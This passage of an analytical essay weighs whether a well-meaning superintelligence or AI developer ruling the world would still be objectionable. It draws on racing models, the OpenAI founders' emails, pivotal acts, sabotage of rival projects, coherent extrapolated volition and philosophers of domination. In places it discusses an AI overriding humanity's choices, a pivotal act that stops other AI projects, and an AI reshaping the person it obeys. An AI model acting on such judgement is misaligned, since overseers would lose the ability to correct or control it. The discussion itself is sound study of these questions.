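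The reply works less well if the rulers disagree about where the boundaries are. Carlsmith accepts that privacy does not entitle anyone to torture a child at home, and that serious abuses can justify intervening in another country. The company head who would forbid redesigned minds may think that redesigning a child's mind is abuse, while her rival may think that forbidding adults to alter themselves is an assault on their freedom. Each can respect boundaries and still regard the other as the aggressor. Carlsmith mentions an interview in which Yudkowsky tried to persuade his host that he would take over an alien civilisation if he could. To make a takeover tempting, Yudkowsky gave the aliens something like factory farming, rather than just pastimes the host would find dull.

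Carlsmith does not claim that tolerance is enough. If his paperclip lovers gradually and lawfully came to own nearly everything, he would consider the resulting universe of paperclips a catastrophic waste, though very different from mass murder. He also expects that tolerant people will need force to defend themselves against intolerant ones. A ruler who really left everyone room to live by their own values would have given up much of the power to decide what is best for everyone, which is the power the objection is about.

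Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition partly to give people less reason to fight over whose values the AI will serve.

### Agreeing to be fair and disagreeing about fairness

Even rulers who want to compromise may disagree about which compromise is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two people each choose a concert. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

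Suppose two players must each choose a concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 points and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. A player who wants the highest total will insist on Bach, which gives 5 points instead of 4. A player who cares most about whoever is worse off will insist on Stravinsky, which gives that person 2 points instead of 1. A third standard, which multiplies the two scores, favours tossing a coin to decide which concert both attend. The players then get 3 and 1.5 points on average, for a product of 4.5, while either concert alone gives 4. Each standard is impartial, since none of them depends on which player is which. But if one player follows the first standard and the other follows the second, they choose different concerts and both get nothing.

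Two equally placed rivals avoid this problem, because every impartial standard leads to a fair coin toss. The rulers in the worked example were equally placed only because each rated the other's plan at 0.6. If one instead rates the other's plan at 0.2, they may disagree about whether his greater unhappiness with that plan entitles him to better odds, and about whether he is really that unhappy.

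Stastny and colleagues tested this with learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation. One type of agent cooperates according to a chosen standard of fairness and punishes a partner that departs from it. This works well when both agents have the same standard, but when their standards differ, each can mistake the other's idea of fairness for cheating. The agents failed to cooperate in such games, and did significantly better once they could switch between several standards. But an agent that adapts readily to its partner's standard is easier to exploit, a trade-off that Stastny and colleagues regard as fundamental. Because these were small games with simple agents, the results show how fairness can lead to conflict but don't establish how often it would.

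AI systems trained by well-meaning companies also appear to end up with different priorities. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values most people approve of, such as fairness to the poor and the success of a business. They put these to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all since superseded. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 cases, and the models diverged widely in over 70,000. Anthropic's Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models favoured efficiency.

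These figures don't measure how often models disagree in everyday use, because the requests were deliberately hard and many came from imaginary users with strong opinions. They also don't measure how much a model would dislike a world run by another, since two models can disagree about whether to write a tasteless comedy routine and still both refuse to help with a massacre.

Giving every AI the same written principles might not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues asked three models to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its own models. Each pair of judges agreed only 68 to 77% of the time. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschooling plan that left out evolution and climate change because they conflicted with the family's beliefs. One judge accepted an answer that provided the plan because everything in it was accurate. Another judged that leaving out well-established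 science violated the requirement to be factual. Human judges disagree about such cases too.

### Cutting corners to win

Rivals who never attack each other can still do great harm by racing. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team's skill is set by chance, and each team chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that the world avoids disaster equals the winner's level of care.

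Every team rates its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. What varies is how teams feel about a rival's safe victory, which is the v of the earlier example. The model calls the difference, 1 − v, enmity. A team that becomes more careful makes its own victory safer, but also makes it more likely that someone else will win. In the version where nobody knows how skilled any team is, these two effects balance when each of n teams chooses a level of care of

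m / (n(1 − v)),

where m is the highest possible skill. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

Suppose there are two teams and m is 0.5, so differences in care matter more than differences in skill. If each team rates a rival's victory at 0.8, both take every precaution and there is no disaster. At 0.6, the chance of disaster is about 38%, and at 0.2 it is 69%. Adding a third team raises the risk at 0.6 to 58%. All these teams want to avoid a disaster, and they risk one only because each would rather win than have a rival win.

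Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. So sharing information, which was one of the remedies for Fearon's first kind of war, may not calm rivals. But the model gives teams no way to make agreements, and openness may make them possible.

### The founders of OpenAI

Something like this happened among the founders of OpenAI, although no superintelligence existed at the time. Many of their emails from 2015 to 2018 became public because one founder, Elon Musk, sued the company.

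In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google had recently bought DeepMind, an AI company led by Demis Hassabis. OpenAI began that December as a non-profit to develop AI for everyone's benefit. A few months later, Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its success would be very bad news because he thought it wanted one mind to rule the world.

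By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided they needed far more money than a non-profit could raise, and they began to negotiate over who would control a new company. That September, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He said the proposed arrangement could give Musk absolute control over the AI they hoped to build. Musk had said he did not want such control, but Sutskever wrote that Musk's conduct in the negotiations suggested it was very important to him. They had founded OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and Musk feared that Hassabis might create one. Sutskever argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

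The same email asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether building AI was really his main motive. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit. He left the board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Court filings made public in early 2026 include private notes from 2017 in which Brockman asked himself whether Musk was the leader he would choose.

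The emails are imperfect evidence, because the parties released many of them to support their side in a lawsuit. Money and credit were also at stake, so the dispute was not purely among altruists. But Sutskever's argument did not depend on Musk being a bad person. Musk may have sincerely believed that he would give up control, but his colleagues still had to decide whether to build a company that relied on him doing so. They had come together because they feared someone else would control AI, and they came to fear the same of one another. Musk left and later started another company in the race to build AI.

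### Planning to act alone

Some people concerned about AI have argued that one careful group may have to act before anyone else agrees to it. According to an earlier essay in Carlsmith's series, Yudkowsky believes the only way to save humanity is a pivotal act, in which someone uses AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. Yudkowsky's example is burning all the specialised chips that AI runs on, though he says he does not advocate this and means only to show how much power the act would take. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do.

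The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that planning a pivotal act makes the world more dangerous well before anyone carries it out. Other developers who learn of or suspect the plan have a reason to hurry and to stop cooperating. The resulting race then seems to confirm that only drastic action will work. In the worked example, two rulers who each rate the other's plan at 0.7 keep the peace as long as neither expects an attack. But if one merely announces that it will act alone when the time comes, the other's best response is to strike first. Keeping the plan secret prevents this only until someone leaks it.

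A defender of pivotal acts can answer that Critch's argument assumes waiting is reasonably safe. If somebody is about to release an AI that will kill everyone, provoking other developers is a minor concern. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely such a release is, and the group judging this may be the one that most overrates the danger or its own plan, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

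Governments may go beyond suspicion and try to stop such a plan. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would try to sabotage a rival's project if it expected the project to give that rival lasting dominance. The state might begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its software, and could go as far as bombing its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat could discourage states from seeking such dominance at all.

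A state may have reason to sabotage a rival's project even if it does not think the rival wicked. Suppose it rates a world it runs itself at 1 and a world run by the rival at 0.6, and that it can cripple the rival's project and restore an even chance of winning at a loss of 0.02. Sabotage then has an expected value of 0.78, compared with 0.6 for letting the rival win. If the other numbers stayed the same, the state would leave the project alone only if it rated the rival's world above 0.96. The calculation leaves out retaliation, which could turn a minor act of sabotage into a destructive war. A benevolent project could lower the risk of sabotage by changing what its rivals expect to happen to them if it succeeds, but they would need some assurance they could check for themselves.

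## Does the objection hold if the AI does what people would want on reflection?

The two company heads would have less reason to fight if neither chose the AI's values. Each could instead leave the choice to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which the AI does what people would agree they want on reflection. Yudkowsky (2004) designed CEV partly to stop well-meaning programmers from becoming dictators.

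Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted most of the benevolent-dictator objection. He complained that other people who thought about AI morality picked a few great principles to program in and never asked what would happen if they had picked wrongly. He thought that whoever happened to program the first superintelligence would have no special right to decide humanity's future, so the AI should refer the question back to humanity.

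### Fred and the two boxes

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses wrong and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision was for box A but his volition was for box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. Extrapolating his volition means working out what this better-informed Fred would choose.

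The AI would also predict what Fred would want if he had thought for longer, had grown up further alongside other people, and were more like the person he wishes he were. Suppose he decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says he is doing it to protect others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI would not count the killing as something he wants. CEV makes this kind of prediction for everyone alive and acts on the wishes that agree.

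Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, as when the AI can't tell whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree once he heard it explained, at a medium distance he would need years of education and argument, and at a long distance he would find his extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

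Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. The AI also needs more agreement to steer people into a narrow future than to keep them out of one. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. That would be a good reason for the AI to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

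This rule would restrain an AI that was too eager to improve people, but it is hard to apply to the company heads. One of them wants only to prevent the redesign of human minds. Her ban might exclude one narrow kind of future or most of the futures open to us, depending on how one counts them.

### Why an AI might extrapolate further than a friend should

Yudkowsky warned people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and have evolved to be too fond of interfering in others' lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Likewise, nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's true volition while that person protests.

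But Yudkowsky thought that "different precautions apply" to an AI. One reason is that simple obedience becomes more dangerous as the servant becomes more powerful. Suppose Fred, who doesn't know most of the ways a wish can go wrong, tells a genie to stop warning him and do as he says. If the genie then granted a fatal wish, Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between it and a murderer with a gun.

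The argument is convincing about fatal wishes. It supports longer extrapolation only if the AI predicts people much better than their friends do and lacks the human urge to meddle, which an AI trained on human writing may have picked up. Fred also can't tell the AI from the politician, since both claim to know what he really wants while he protests. He may still object that nobody asked him, even if the AI is right.

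### Giving people less to fight over

Two of Yudkowsky's reasons for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) answer the objection directly. He argued that programmers should not hijack humanity's future or give people a motive to fight over the AI's starting design.

He supported both with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda's programmers were building a superintelligence and were cautious enough to fear ruining the future by their own standards. He would advise them not to trust their present selves, and to have the AI work out what they would want if they knew more. They would give him the same advice, and would also tell him to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. He concluded that he should follow the advice he would give them.

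However, the two sides agree partly because they expect different results. The terrorists in Yudkowsky's story accept CEV because they hope that everyone, after enough reflection, will see the truth of Islam. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later account of the proposal in the online encyclopedia Arbital, compares such people to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but both trust the experimental method. It concedes that agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer.

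A ruler who suspects he would lose out under CEV still has a reason to fight. In the earlier example, a ruler could get 0.82 by striking first at a rival who waited. The rulers would keep the peace under CEV only if both expected its result to be worth more than that. Yudkowsky admitted he did not know whether two careful projects would find something to fight over. He hoped that as long as the projects didn't know either, they could agree not to care.

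### How Yudkowsky demoted the proposal

Yudkowsky began revising CEV within two days of writing it down. He decided that he had confused a way of finding out what humanity wants with a description of a pleasant world. In the revised version, the AI would first work out what system people would want, which might be a constitution, a different kind of AI or nothing. CEV would then replace itself with that system or shut down.

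He also made the rule about agreement optional, so the starting design might leave it out. His reason was that if every change required wide agreement, people might never manage to replace the programmers' first design with something better. Leaving the rule out makes the programmers' mistakes easier to undo, but it also weakens the protection against an AI that steers everybody towards its own idea of what is good for them.

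On Arbital he no longer recommends CEV for the first superintelligence, because he thinks it is too complicated for anyone to get right on the first attempt. He says the first AI should carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger, such as one of the pivotal acts discussed earlier, and people could agree in advance to use the second for CEV. In a note added in 2023, he wrote that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV even after long deliberation.

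This order of events brings the objection back. Whoever controls the first AI will be able to stop everyone else from building one, and the public will have only a promise that CEV comes next. Arbital mentions commitments or checks and balances that might hold the group to its promise, but these would have to constrain the most powerful people in the world.

### Should it matter who builds it?

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, AI researcher Nate Soares (2022) argues that it shouldn't matter who does the job if they do it correctly. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but he doesn't expect one and thinks some small group will have to prevent a catastrophe. He says that group should remove the danger and then leave the question of what the future should be like to a process that allows for moral progress. If the group locked in its own values instead, it would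 impose them on later generations, as the Romans would have imposed theirs on us if they had done the same.

He thinks a good process would produce much the same outcome no matter who started it. He even guesses that an AI extrapolating his wishes alone would do almost the same as one extrapolating everyone's, because on reflection he would want humanity to choose its own future.

The argument depends on the condition "if they do it correctly", and the public can't see whether a group is meeting it. Soares says that, as far as he knows, all the serious researchers are trying not to impose their own values, and they take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted. He also expects that people competent and sane enough to align a superintelligence would tend to give the power away. The first claim comes from inside the group it praises. The second may be true, but it can't be checked yet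 because nobody has aligned a superintelligence. OpenAI's founders also came together to prevent an AI dictatorship, but within two years some of them suspected another founder of wanting one.

A commenter on Soares's essay objected that there is no neutral way to work out what people would want on reflection. There are many ways to do this for the same people, and anyone choosing a method has to rely on preferences about what counts as good reflection. The commenter thought the builders would therefore influence the result whatever they did, but did not consider this a disaster.

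A defender replied that people would converge on the questions that matter most, such as whether slavery is wrong, and could each go their own way on others, such as which flavour of ice cream is best. The company heads' dispute about redesigned minds fits neither category. The stakes are very high, and people can't each go their own way if some of them care about what happens to everyone's children.

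Soares's claim is testable in principle. Several groups with very different values could each design an extrapolation process independently, then compare the results. Matching results would be strong evidence that the choice of builder hardly matters. The test would require an AI that could carry out the extrapolation, so for now his claim is a guess.

### Who counts

Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive today and use the result to determine whether to add chimpanzees. Arbital gives several reasons for leaving animals out at the start. Giving them a say might be a mistake, their extrapolated wishes might be bizarre, and if people would want to include them after enough thought, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) will include them anyway.

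Arbital acknowledges that the builders could use the same reasons to leave out everyone but themselves. Its remaining answer is that people who are left out may oppose the project, while animals won't. But babies and members of uncontacted tribes can't oppose it either. CEV includes them because ignoring powerless people seems unfair, their relatives might take offence, and "everyone alive" is a simple line to draw. These are reasonable grounds, but the designer has still decided whom to include.

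A commenter on Arbital listed other ways to share influence. The AI could instead include everyone who has ever lived, add future generations, or weight people by the power they already have. The commenter argued that none of these is the obvious choice, and that equal votes are an odd way to prevent a fight. A company head with an even chance of controlling the future would have to give that up for one vote in about eight billion. To remove his motive for fighting, the designer might have to give him much more, which would be unfair to everybody else.

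### How far to extrapolate

If the AI extrapolates only a little from what people want now, their present prejudices will survive. An AI that had done only what Americans of 1800 would readily accept might have preserved slavery. If it extrapolates much further, it may arrive at wishes that nobody alive can understand.

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this difficulty through stories about humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, they lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies die.

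In another story, the humans try to do what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. After much controversy, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about what ants would want, because an ant that could understand the choice would be a very different creature. The council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be acting on its own view of what is good for ants, as a benevolent dictator would.

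Conitzer argues more generally that a superintelligence will be hard to instruct sensibly, even if it is obedient, because it will have options that no human has imagined and that human concepts fit badly. This would matter less if people, unlike ants, could learn to understand almost anything with enough help. He takes that possibility seriously but is not confident of it, and points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work.

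If there were facts about right and wrong and the AI could discover them, it would not have to guess what people would want. Different builders might then reach the same answer, as Soares hopes, but people might dislike it. Conitzer asks whether we would accept it if the right thing to do turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

### Combining wishes that disagree

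People may still disagree after full reflection, however well the AI works out what they would want. Suppose humanity then divides into three equal groups with different views on redesigning minds. In an open future, anyone may redesign their own mind. In a licensed future, officials decide each case, and in a closed future, nobody may. One group, the traditionalists, would most like a closed future but would prefer an open future to a licensed one, because they fear giving officials power over people's minds even more than letting everyone choose.

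| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liberals** | Open | Licensed | Closed |
| **Moderates** | Licensed | Closed | Open |
| **Traditionalists** | Closed | Open | Licensed |

Two of the three groups prefer open to licensed, two prefer licensed to closed, and two prefer closed to open, so whichever future the AI picks, a two-thirds majority would rather have a different one.

If the AI holds votes between pairs of futures, a designer who sets the order of the votes decides the result, because the future left out of the first vote always wins. If it starts with open against licensed, open wins and then loses to closed. If it starts with licensed against closed, licensed wins and then loses to open.

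CEV takes account of how strongly people feel, which could break the cycle. Suppose each group gives its favourite option 10 points and its least favourite 0. For their second choices, the liberals give licensed 8, the moderates give closed 3 and the traditionalists give open 2. Licensed then wins with 18 points, against 13 for closed and 12 for open. But this assumes that 10 points stand for the same strength of feeling in every group. If the traditionalists feel twice as strongly as the others and the AI doubles their scores, closed wins with 23. So somebody has to decide how to compare one person's feelings with another's.

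Yudkowsky answers that the AI should act only where people's wishes agree. Where they don't, it should keep acceptable options open and not try to decide, according to a statement of his in the wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. That is sensible if people only need more time. But if the AI stays out of this dispute and nobody else intervenes, people will start redesigning their minds, and the liberals will win by default. The three groups could vote on a combining rule, but the designer would need another rule to count that vote.

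Some disagreements don't produce a cycle. When nearly everybody wants the same thing, such as an end to a plague, almost any rule will lead to the same decision. The choice of rule matters most on contested questions, which benevolent rulers would also fight about.

The rule can also contain a mistake that its designers overlook. Arbital suggests that extrapolated people might bargain as if in a parliament, so that a minority could use its influence on what it cares about most. In the original version of this idea, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Yudkowsky added in 2023 that Thomas Cederborg had found a serious flaw in that version.

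Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If bargaining fails, there is a 99% chance of a future worth 1 and a 1% chance of a future worth −100, for an expected value of −0.01. Everyone else would be better off accepting a future worth 0, so the 1% can demand almost everything. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not smart enough to implement CEV.

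### Who checks the result

Arbital illustrates the problem of checking a CEV system's recommendations with the example of ancient Greeks who build one. If they look at the future it recommends, they may be horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle and override the system. If they don't look, they may miss an error that turns the world into paperclips.

Yudkowsky suggested that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. On Arbital he imagines the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to adjust the result in their own favour.

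The judge may be unable to tell moral progress from disaster. Yudkowsky thinks even a very good future is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies us, just as modern America would have horrified most Americans of 1800. Suppose half of all CEV designs work, and a judge rejects 60% of the working designs and 95% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 designs, he approves 20 of the 50 that work and two or three of the 50 that don't. His approval is good evidence, since about 89% of the designs he approves work, but he rejects most of the good futures. A more broad-minded judge would approve more of them, but probably more disasters too.

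The AI's programmers might also find that most people, even after reflection, are selfish. Yudkowsky worried that 80% of people might vote for a rule that let anybody create conscious beings and torture them. He would not let the programmers write in a bill of rights to prevent this, because he regards that as taking over the world. He would let them switch the AI off before its operation became irrevocable, and try up to three designs. By his count, choosing among three designs gives the programmers only 1.6 bits of influence over the future, but one bit is enough to decide whether the world has redesigned minds.

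Arbital proposes a more elaborate check. The AI would also extrapolate the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and give them a veto over humanity's answer. If they used it, the AI would try again, leaving out the wishes that would lead someone with unchecked power to ignore everyone else. If they vetoed that answer too, the AI would shut down. This seems a reasonable precaution against a cruel majority, but it gives the contributors a power that nobody else has and assumes that their reflective judgement can be trusted.

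Someone must decide that the whole system works. Yudkowsky's rule is that programmers should not irrevocably launch an AI until they have verified that it is better than they are at checking whether such an AI works. But the programmers have to make that judgement themselves, and the public has to trust them. A company head who could run CEV on everyone could also run it on himself and announce the result as humanity's will. Outsiders could not detect this from the result, because they don't know what humanity would want after reflection.

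### Obeying one person

An AI that obeys only one person still has to make choices like these. Suppose the company head tells his superintelligence to make Mars habitable as fast as possible. If it followed his words alone, it might take the Earth apart for materials. To follow his intentions, it has to guess whether he would cut down California's redwoods to finish a few months earlier, and how many laws he would be willing to break. It can't ask him about everything, and his answers may depend on how it words the questions.

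He also wants different things at different times. If he gives a reckless order while drunk, the AI has to choose between what he wants now and what he will wish it had done in the morning. If he has grown bitter over the years, it has to choose between his present self and the idealist who founded the company. He can tell it which self to obey, but that instruction will also come from one of those selves.

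A single person's preferences can form the same kind of cycle as the three groups' preferences. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experimenters have produced this pattern in real people. An AI that offered him the toppings two at a time could lead him to any of the three by choosing the order.

The AI would also change the man it obeyed, because every conversation would affect him a little, and a superintelligence could predict how. If it cared only about carrying out his orders, it would have a reason to turn him into someone who gave orders that were easy to carry out. The AI would then decide what he wanted, even though he would still seem to be in charge.

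To avoid this, the AI would have to care about what kind of person he wants to become, and help him become that person. It would then be doing CEV for one person, and everyone else would get whatever he would wish for them on reflection. If Soares is right about himself, some people would wish for humanity to decide, but a cruel man might wish for something horrible, and the AI would help him get it.

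An AI with less power can handle many of these problems as a good assistant does, by taking small steps it can undo and asking when it is unsure. A ruler in a hurry to remake the world might not do this.

### Asking the public

Developers already have to choose how their AI systems behave, and they can ask the public without extrapolating what people would want on reflection. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models.

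People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The average doesn't show whether everyone disagreed about one time in five or a fifth of the participants disagreed nearly every time. Only people who disagreed nearly every time would have much reason to feel that somebody else's values governed the AI.

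The researchers tried two ways of turning these answers into new rules. An AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the public's. Separately, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes by hand. The researcher picked up subtler points, such as how participants wanted a model to respond to an indirect hint of suicide, but this method would not work with very many participants. The automated method could handle far more answers, though its results depended on how the model interpreted the existing rules.

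CEV would ask what people would want after years of learning and reflection, while this survey recorded their first reactions. OpenAI notes that participants judged each case separately, without weighing one principle against another. They might have changed their minds if they had compared the principles. But OpenAI published the data, so outsiders can check the findings against what participants said, whereas nobody can yet check a claim about what people would say after fifty years of reflection.

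OpenAI also writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in public feedback to help keep humanity in control of how people use AI and how it behaves. In the 2025 exercise, the public had only an advisory role. OpenAI wrote the rules and chose the requests that people saw, and its internal reviewers adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. The researchers did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

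## Would rule by a truly benevolent AI still be wrong?

Suppose a superintelligence has good values and everybody knows it. Nobody has to rely on its self-assessment, and no well-meaning rival is fighting it over a different plan. Most of the benevolent-dictator objection then no longer applies, because the objection depends on the chance of error.

Imagine that this AI has ruled for forty years. It ended war in its first week and has left nearly everything else to people, who hold elections, publish what they like and argue about schools and taxes. It could overrule any of their decisions but has never done so. Several philosophers have given reasons to think something would still be wrong.

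### A horse on a loose rein

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that people under such a ruler would be unfree. He relies on an account of freedom by Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of what philosophers call republicanism. Pettit rejects the more familiar view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. On that view, the AI's subjects would be about as free as anyone has ever been. In Pettit's example, a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

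Pettit calls the rider's position domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the people who suffer it have no control over it, even if it is neither random nor unkind. A king's wise ban on a dangerous drug is arbitrary, but the same ban would not be if voters could repeal it.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs Sparrow's argument in steps, roughly as follows.

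1. We should want to be free.
2. If we want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in our choices without our control, so it would dominate us.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck explains why this matters by comparing it to flying. People board planes despite a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds. If Sparrow is right, building a superintelligence is like boarding that plane, because even the best outcome would be bad.

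Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator even if it interfered with us only when this was good for us. Pettit makes a similar point about paternalism, arguing that someone who overrides your choices for your own good acts on his view of your interests rather than your own.

Another reply is that the AI could ask people what they want and then do it. Sparrow thinks this is not enough either, because a government must listen to its citizens and also lose power if it fails to convince them. Their ultimate check on it is the ability to overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so people would depend on its willingness to keep listening.

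That standard may be too strict. The army of almost any democracy could seize power, yet few citizens think their generals dominate them. Sparrow could answer that a coup needs thousands of soldiers, many of whom would refuse to take part, whereas a superintelligence would need nobody's help. But that answer makes citizens' freedom depend partly on the good character of soldiers, and it is not obvious why the good character of an AI should not count too.

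Sparrow also uses what Pettit calls the eyeball test. In a free society, a rich citizen and a poor one can look each other in the eye, because neither has to bow or flatter to stay safe. Sparrow argues that people could not have such a relationship with a superintelligence and would be more like its pets. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that we might become pets if we were lucky.

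The test seems weaker once everyone knows the AI is good. A newspaper editor could call it a fool without fear of punishment, so she would have no reason to flatter it. She would still be far less capable than the AI, but unequal ability isn't domination. A heavyweight boxer and his frail neighbour can look each other in the eye because the police would arrest the boxer if he attacked. Nobody could arrest the AI, so the result of the test again depends on whether people could control it.

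### Would it be bad if God existed?

Luck puts God in the AI's place in Sparrow's argument. God could also interfere in our choices in ways we can't control. If having that power is enough to dominate us, and domination is bad for us, we should prefer a world without God.

The question is about what to hope for, so it applies to atheists too. Someone can believe there is no God and still think it would be good if there were one. Luck calls such a person a pro-theist. Luck avoids the God of any particular scripture, since the God who let Job's children die might well seem arbitrary. His argument requires only a being with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI. This being must be able to intervene in the world, but it need never do so.

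Luck checks whether any of Sparrow's reasons for thinking that a friendly AI would dominate us fails to apply to God. God's goodness does not exempt him, because Sparrow has already said that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. God might consult people before acting, but they could not remove him from power. He also fails the eyeball test more clearly than an AI would, because he is further above us than any AI.

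The remaining possibility is an agent that cannot want to harm us. Sparrow suggests that an AI built with such fixed limits on its desires might not count as an agent, and so might not be truly intelligent. Luck replies that most people are unable to want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. A perfectly good God could not have immoral desires, and believers don't usually think this makes God less of an agent. So perhaps an AI that could never want to be unfriendly would also be an agent.

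Luck finds no difference between God and a benevolent AI that would exempt God from Sparrow's objection. Anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God must therefore reject at least one of Sparrow's premises. A committed republican can instead consistently accept the premises and hope that there is no God, though Luck thinks many people will find this conclusion surprising.

He suggests that pro-theists should reject the premise that we should want to be free, at least if this means completely free. He asks us to compare two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps people to transform themselves, but despite its efforts they become decadent and fearful. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient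 life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops the attack.

The second future is clearly better, although the AI in it dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want to be optimally free instead of maximally free. He means that we should have as much freedom as we can under a ruler that could interfere with us but would do so only when that was right. The ruler would count our loss of freedom as a reason not to interfere. It would not stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly, but it would stop one from burning a child with a cigarette.

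Luck finds some support for this in family life. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children as little as they can, but that completely removing their power to do so would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck uses the example to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children.

The aliens example is well chosen because the usual republican answer, that a power answerable to the people should prevent atrocities, as courts and police do, fails here. When the people themselves are committing the atrocity, only a power outside their control can stop them. But that power could also override every other choice they made, and the example doesn't establish how much domination is worth accepting as insurance against a crime that humanity might never attempt.

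Luck's reply also concerns only what we should want to exist. A superintelligence, unlike God, would rule because particular people built it and gave it power, probably over the protests of others. A woman could be glad if God existed and still object if her neighbour built something similar and placed her under its rule. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us, and he says that developing one may turn out very badly for other reasons.

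### A good despot and a kind father

Someone who doesn't share Pettit's idea of freedom might still worry about how such a ruler would affect the people it ruled. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot. He argued that the despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good. He would need to know what every official in every district was doing and supervise them all with only 24 hours in a day, which a superintelligence could probably do.

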